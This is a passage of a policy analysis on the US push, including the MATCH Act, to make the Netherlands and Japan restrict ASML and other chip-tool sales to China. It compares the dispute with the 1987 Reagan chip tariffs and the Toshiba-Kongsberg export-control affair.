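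The Dutch parliament made a different argument in a letter to Congress in early December, warning that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The worry is plausible because ASML pays for research out of its sales, and a Chinese factory that can't get a Dutch machine has more reason to buy a Chinese one, even a worse one. But China was already spending heavily on its own toolmakers while ASML's sales there were growing, so continued sales would not necessarily discourage that spending. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) noted that it is unusual for a parliament to write to another country's legislature in this way.

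The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supported the Dutch position on November 30, voicing serious concerns about the bill. Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise" before a technology summit that his government was hosting with France. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports both statements. The outlet is Chinese state media and has an obvious interest in publicizing a quarrel between allies, but the Dutch press describes the same campaign. Other European countries also have a direct stake. ASML's optics come from Zeiss in Germany, and later versions of the bill list optics and lasers among the components that officials should consider controlling.

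Japan has been less prominent in this dispute, although the bill would apply to Tokyo Electron and Nikon on the same terms as to ASML. Tokyo Electron competes with American companies in much of what it sells, so Japanese companies are easier to accuse of profiting from American restraint than Dutch ones.

### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act gained support in the autumn as part of a wider push against chip sales to China. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported in November that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, saw growing agreement on limits after a spying scandal. The scandal concerned Nvidia rather than Dutch or Japanese machines, but lawmakers wanted to attach the MATCH Act and other bills to the annual defense bill.

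On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Politico's account in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's was the last approval the measures needed before they could join the defense package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

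It is less clear which version they agreed on. Faisal describes the original bill's 150-day deadline and the milder rule on servicing, under which ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines. He presents that rule as a concession from the negotiations, but Baumgartner's committee text had contained it since April. If he is right about the 150 days, allies have kept the milder servicing rule but lost the extra time.

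Congress had not yet passed the defense bill on December 7, and the Dutch were still trying to change it. Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress a few days earlier (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026).

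### Tariffs and other means of pressure

There is no public record of the United States threatening Japan or the Netherlands with tariffs over chip controls, as it threatened Japan in 1987 over the semiconductor agreement. It has applied pressure through export-control law, with the reported warning of 2024, the exemption that it could withdraw, and now the MATCH Act. Under the bill, if the Dutch government refused, the United States would restrict the same ASML machines that the two governments disagree about rather than tax an unrelated Dutch product.

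Tariffs and export controls have nonetheless begun to appear in the same agreements. The US-Taiwan trade agreement of February 2026 lowered the US tariff on most Taiwanese goods to 15 percent, and its economic-security commitments include cooperation with Washington on export controls. A US-Malaysia agreement of October 2025 is worded more strongly, calling for Malaysia to align with American export controls and to prevent its companies from supplying what American companies are barred from supplying.

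The European Union accepted something similar but looser in its August 2025 joint statement with the United States, which capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent. In it, the EU also said it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". This passage accompanied a European plan to buy American AI chips and did not mention lithography machines. EU member states also still largely control their own export licensing, so the statement did not commit the Dutch government to refuse any particular sale by ASML.

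All three deals combined export controls with many other subjects, including investment, purchases and market access. None of them assigned a separate monetary value to the export-control promise, as Reagan's officials had done for each of their two complaints against Japan. The deals show only that these governments made promises on technology security in negotiations where they mainly wanted tariff relief.

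## How the 1987 tariffs are cited as a precedent, and how well the comparison holds

No published proposal for tariffs on Japan or the Netherlands over chip controls seems to cite 1987 as its model. The closest is the White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which doesn't mention 1987. It calls for allies to follow American export controls and not to "backfill", or take orders that American companies have to refuse. If allies backfill anyway, the plan recommends using the foreign direct product rule and "secondary tariffs", meaning tariffs on a country because of its dealings with another. *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as preventing backfilling by threat. The plan doesn't name any country or explain how the tariffs would work.

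### What people use 1987 to argue

In 2018 John Hemmings and James Amedeo used the tariffs as evidence that a country can win a trade war. Their National Interest article, *Lessons from the America-Japan Trade War of the 1980s*, lists the 100 percent tariffs on electronics among the measures Washington took against Japan and argues that President Trump could make China "blink" too. But the American victory it describes is the Plaza Accord, a currency agreement reached in 1985, two years before the tariffs. The article also gives advice about China, and it mentions that Japan was an ally mainly as a difference between the two cases.

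Christopher Cytera drew the opposite lesson in a 2023 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), arguing that American protectionism failed against Japan and will fail against China. Cytera attributes the decline of Japanese chipmakers in the 1990s to their slow response to companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, which design chips and pay others to make them. The article wrongly states that the tariffs followed when the 1986 deal "collapsed". The agreement ran its full five years and outlasted the tariffs imposed over dumping. Cytera also expects Japan and South Korea to give in to American pressure over their most sensitive exports to China. The article therefore uses 1987 as evidence that tariffs don't win an industrial contest, not that allies resist pressure.

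Other writers compare the old rivalry with Japan to the present one with China. Paul Nadeau does so in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war*, written soon after the American controls of October 2022. Nadeau credits American innovation and the collapse of Japan's bubble economy, rather than the chip agreements, with restoring the American position. Japan was also a treaty ally with no military ambitions against the United States, so the Pentagon's worst fear was depending on Japanese suppliers. Compact's *What Trump Got Right About Reagan and Tariffs* makes a similar comparison. Because these comparisons treat 1980s Japan as the counterpart of today's China, they are a poor guide to handling today's Japan.

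China's state media have used the 1980s to warn Japan against joining the controls. According to Global Times' *Tokyo eyes chip revival, but its obedience to US in the way* (2023), the concessions Japan made in the 1986 agreement led directly to the downfall of its chip industry. The article doesn't mention the tariffs, and its claim is hard to reconcile with the large profits that Japanese chipmakers earned in 1988, when the agreement was helping to keep memory prices high.

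*The Case for a Taiwan-US Semiconductor Agreement*, published in The Diplomat in March 2025, gives the most favorable account of Reagan's methods. It appeared after the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, under the threat of tariffs, had promised to invest $100 billion in the United States. The article contrasts Trump, who dealt directly with one company, with Reagan, who negotiated with a government. It quotes Reagan saying that the tariffs removed so far were "just proportionate" to Japan's return to the agreement. But Reagan's government alone decided what was proportionate, and the larger part of the tariffs, imposed over market access, stayed in place for four years. The article recommends a formal agreement with Taiwan, partly to coordinate export controls, and warns that success against TSMC would encourage Washington to use tariffs on other partners.

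Current proposals for chip tariffs have aims other than pressing allies over chip controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September 2026 that a planned semiconductor tariff would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The exemption would reward investment, not export controls. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) recommends tariffs on Chinese-made chips and zero-tariff deals with allies, which is nearly the reverse of Reagan's tariffs on an ally.

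### Comparing the two disputes

Reagan could accuse Japan of breaking a signed agreement. In the tariff proclamation, published by the Reagan Library, he wrote of Japan's obligations that "to date these obligations have not been met." The United States has no comparable document from the Dutch or the Japanese on chipmaking equipment. Some officials preferred to call the result of the January 2023 talks an "understanding", according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. When the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler threatened unilateral action in June 2025, he complained that other countries were undermining American controls by backfilling, according to van Gerven (2025), *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*. His complaint was that allies were not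 following American rules, whereas Reagan's was that Japan had broken its own promises.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because the 1986 agreement didn't clearly promise what Reagan said it did. More recent trade deals could also give the United States new promises to enforce, and lawyers are already arguing over the deals' wording. Yee (2026), in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*, asks what "alignment" with American controls requires under the deal with Taiwan. A future administration could accuse Taiwan of breaking that promise much as Reagan accused Japan, and the text might be no clearer than the 1986 agreement was.

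The demands differ more. Washington wanted Japan to buy more foreign chips and charge more for its own. Japanese chipmakers disliked these demands, but the higher prices made them a great deal of money. ASML would have no similar gain to offset leaving the Chinese market. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a spring 2026 CSIS paper by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, notes that ASML earned 27 percent of its 2025 revenue in China, compared with roughly 16 percent in the United States. Subsidized chip factories in America, Europe and Japan may replace some of the lost Chinese orders, though probably not all.

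The complaint about third-country dumping is the part of the 1987 dispute that most resembles the present one. Washington told Japan how its companies should behave in Hong Kong and Singapore, where neither government made the rules. It now wants to decide what Dutch and Japanese companies may do in China. American firms had a commercial interest both times, since they were losing orders to allied competitors. But the earlier complaint was only about price, and nobody claimed that selling cheap DRAMs in Singapore endangered the United States.

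Both policies could make memory more expensive for buyers. The 1986 agreement contributed to a DRAM shortage that hurt American computer makers. Benson and Linafelter warn that cutting the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC off from ASML's machines and servicing would reduce supply when demand from AI data centers had already raised memory prices by about 90 percent in one quarter. The effect would be delayed, though, because Chinese factories would keep the machines they have.

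#### Tariffs and technology

Tariffs give the United States less leverage in the chip trade than they did in 1987. Bown found that the country bought 27 percent of the world's semiconductor imports in 1995 but only 5 percent in 2019. Its share fell because most companies that put chips into devices had moved to Asia. American technology became the better means of pressure, as the 2020 action against Huawei showed.

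Tariffs are also less practical here, because a tariff on ASML's machines would fall on American chip factories, which can't buy the most advanced machines from anyone else. Reagan avoided this problem by taxing televisions instead of chips, and Trump could tax some other Dutch product. But the foreign direct product rule and controls on American parts put pressure on ASML directly.

Both kinds of pressure work because the ally depends on the United States, which explains why an ally might give way in either case. Japan needed American customers in the 1980s, and ASML needs American components. CEPA's *Dutch Dilemma* reports that an American official reminded Dutch diplomats in 2019 that Washington had the authority to restrict exports of those components. But foreign companies can sometimes replace American parts, and each threat gives them more reason to try, while Japanese television makers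 had no similar way to stop needing American customers. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005 as foreign firms removed American components from their designs to escape export controls.

In 1985, American toolmakers opposed the SIA's petition against Japan because Japanese chipmakers were buying their machines and American chipmakers weren't. An industry official said that only Japanese orders were keeping these firms alive. American toolmakers now complain that Dutch and Japanese competitors can sell to customers the American firms have had to give up.

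#### Two allies and their means of hitting back

In 1987 the United States had to persuade one government, Japan's. It now needs at least two to cooperate, and if only one of Japan and the Netherlands stops its companies' sales, that country loses business to the other. The Netherlands also belongs to the European Union, whose members still largely control their own export licensing but share a common tariff policy. An American threat over ASML's parts is therefore mainly a problem for the Dutch government, while a tariff on Dutch goods would involve the whole EU, with its much larger market.

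In 1987, Japan could either complain to GATT or give up the semiconductor agreement, and it chose to complain. The EU has stronger options. After Washington's July 2024 warning about ASML and Tokyo Electron, Matthew Eitel wrote in CEPA's *No Carrots, Just Sticks* that the Dutch could ask the EU for countermeasures, such as tariffs or restrictions on American intellectual property, under a then-untested law. Unnamed Japanese officials said they would not comply, and the Biden administration soon suggested the exemption that Japan and the Netherlands later received.

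Allies also have to fear Chinese retaliation if they comply with Washington, whereas no rival power could punish Japan for giving in to Reagan. China supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and graphite and has repeatedly restricted mineral exports. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. Benson and Linafelter add that allies who refuse Washington's demands may fear American tariffs or the loss of American weapons and intelligence.

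### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

Another dispute from 1987, over export controls on the Soviet bloc, resembles the present one more closely than the chip tariffs do. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan had coordinated these controls since 1949 through a committee called CoCom. The committee met in secret and decided unanimously which products to restrict. No treaty bound its members, and each government enforced the rules on its own companies.

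In 1981 a Soviet importer approached Toshiba Machine, part of the Toshiba group, for equipment to make submarine propellers. The company had refused such requests before, but according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), it changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling the Soviets similar equipment against CoCom's rules. France defended its sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well". Toshiba Machine supplied computer-controlled milling machines, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, helped calibrate them. A shipyard in Leningrad used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track.

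The news broke in 1987. On July 1, less than three months after the chip tariffs began, nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. Toshiba was already one of the chipmakers the tariffs were meant to hurt. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) describes how the company fired executives, hired lobbyists and apologized to Americans in full-page newspaper advertisements. Lawmakers wanted to ban imports from both companies, and some wanted to punish the Japanese government too.

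Japan raised the penalties for illegal exports in September 1987, and Norway passed a new export-control law that December. An investigation found that since the early 1970s Kongsberg had also worked with machine-tool companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment. Those governments then investigated their own companies and discovered more violations. But nearly a year after the scandal broke, Japanese courts fined Toshiba just $15,000, which infuriated Congress again.

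In August 1988 Reagan signed a trade act that barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling to the United States for three years. It also barred their parent companies from American government contracts for the same period, with exceptions. Congress had weakened the sanctions because the American military needed some of the companies' products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles. For future violations, the act allowed import bans and let the attorney general sue foreign companies for the cost of restoring America's military position. One estimate put that cost at $8 billion in the Toshiba case.

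American pressure clearly led allies to enforce their rules better within months in this case. But they had already agreed to those rules, and quieter Soviet submarines threatened Norway and Japan as well as the United States. By contrast, ASML sells to China under rules that the Dutch government wrote, and a Dutch minister can deny that the remaining sales endanger the Netherlands. Bown also warns that the harsher the penalties for violations under the 1988 act, the less willing allies would be to add new products to CoCom's list. Nobody found out how serious this problem was, because the Soviet Union collapsed three years later.

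The affair added to already strong resentment. By the 1980s European and Japanese officials suspected Washington of defining CoCom's restrictions to catch their companies' products and spare American ones. ASML's chief executive has voiced a similar suspicion about today's controls. The image of the sledgehammers also lasted, and the Global Times article opened with it in 2023, when Japan was deciding whether to restrict its own equipment sales.

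An earlier dispute shows what can happen when allies never accepted the rules. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan extended American sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and fulfill their contracts, and the Soviet Union was hardly affected. The MATCH Act relies on the same kind of claim to jurisdiction over foreign companies. The companies it covers depend more on American technology than the pipeline suppliers did, so they would have more to lose by ignoring Washington.

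### What Bown, Lind and Mastanduno conclude about China

Bown argues that the United States can't protect itself by restricting only its own companies, because Dutch and Japanese companies could replace them in China. He also doesn't think it can keep forcing its allies to help, because Japan and the Netherlands are democracies whose leaders have to convince voters that the controls serve their country's security. He accepts that blaming Washington may sometimes protect an ally from Chinese retaliation. In the long term, he prefers shared intelligence, which would also let allies stop American officials from "seeing threats that are not there."

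In an article published on January 24, 2023, he wrote that agreement with the two governments had proved elusive, but they reached an understanding with Washington within days. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, credits persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and the goodwill that the Biden administration had built up, partly through cooperation on Russia. But a former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed only "under significant duress", with American extraterritorial controls as "hammers in the background". These accounts are compatible, since the Dutch may have found the security argument reasonable and also known what could happen if they rejected it.

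Lind and Mastanduno are more pessimistic than Bown. They expect the list of restricted products to keep growing, as CoCom's did, until allies lose interest in enforcing it. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Unlike the Soviet Union, China doesn't directly threaten Western Europe. The Soviets obtained a great deal of Western technology but were bad at using it. Chinese companies are much better at using such technology, so a leaky embargo would achieve less against China.

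They advise keeping the controls narrow and avoiding extraterritorial sanctions on allies. They also oppose proposals for a new CoCom, because a formal organization would force countries to choose sides in public. Some might refuse to join, and Washington would then be tempted to punish them. Bown places more importance on getting allies to harmonize their rules, though he doesn't want to return to the methods of 1949 or 1988 either.

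Supporters of pressure think waiting for agreement is the greater risk. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, calls for both "incentives and leverage" to bring the Netherlands and Japan fully into line. Some of Lind and Mastanduno's own evidence could support this position. Chinese companies stockpiled DUV machines after Washington announced its controls but before its allies followed. Lind and Mastanduno treat that delay as a weakness of negotiating with one government at a time, but it is also an argument for a deadline like the MATCH Act's.

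Much of their evidence about smuggling also concerns chips, which are small enough to fit in a shoebox. Lithography machines are far harder to hide, and Benson and Linafelter estimate that China's own production meets only about 1 percent of its need for them. Lind and Mastanduno's general argument implies that controls on such machines work best before China can replace them. If so, someone who thinks the next few years of AI development are decisive might accept a serious quarrel with the Dutch to gain that time.

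That calculation depends on what allies do after they give in. CoCom's members agreed to its rules but often enforced them badly, and an ally that adopts controls under threat has less reason to look for violations. Washington would have only a few large lithography suppliers to watch, whereas CoCom had to cover machine-tool makers all over Europe and Japan. It would be harder to watch the many smaller companies that make the parts Chinese toolmakers need to build replacements for ASML's machines.
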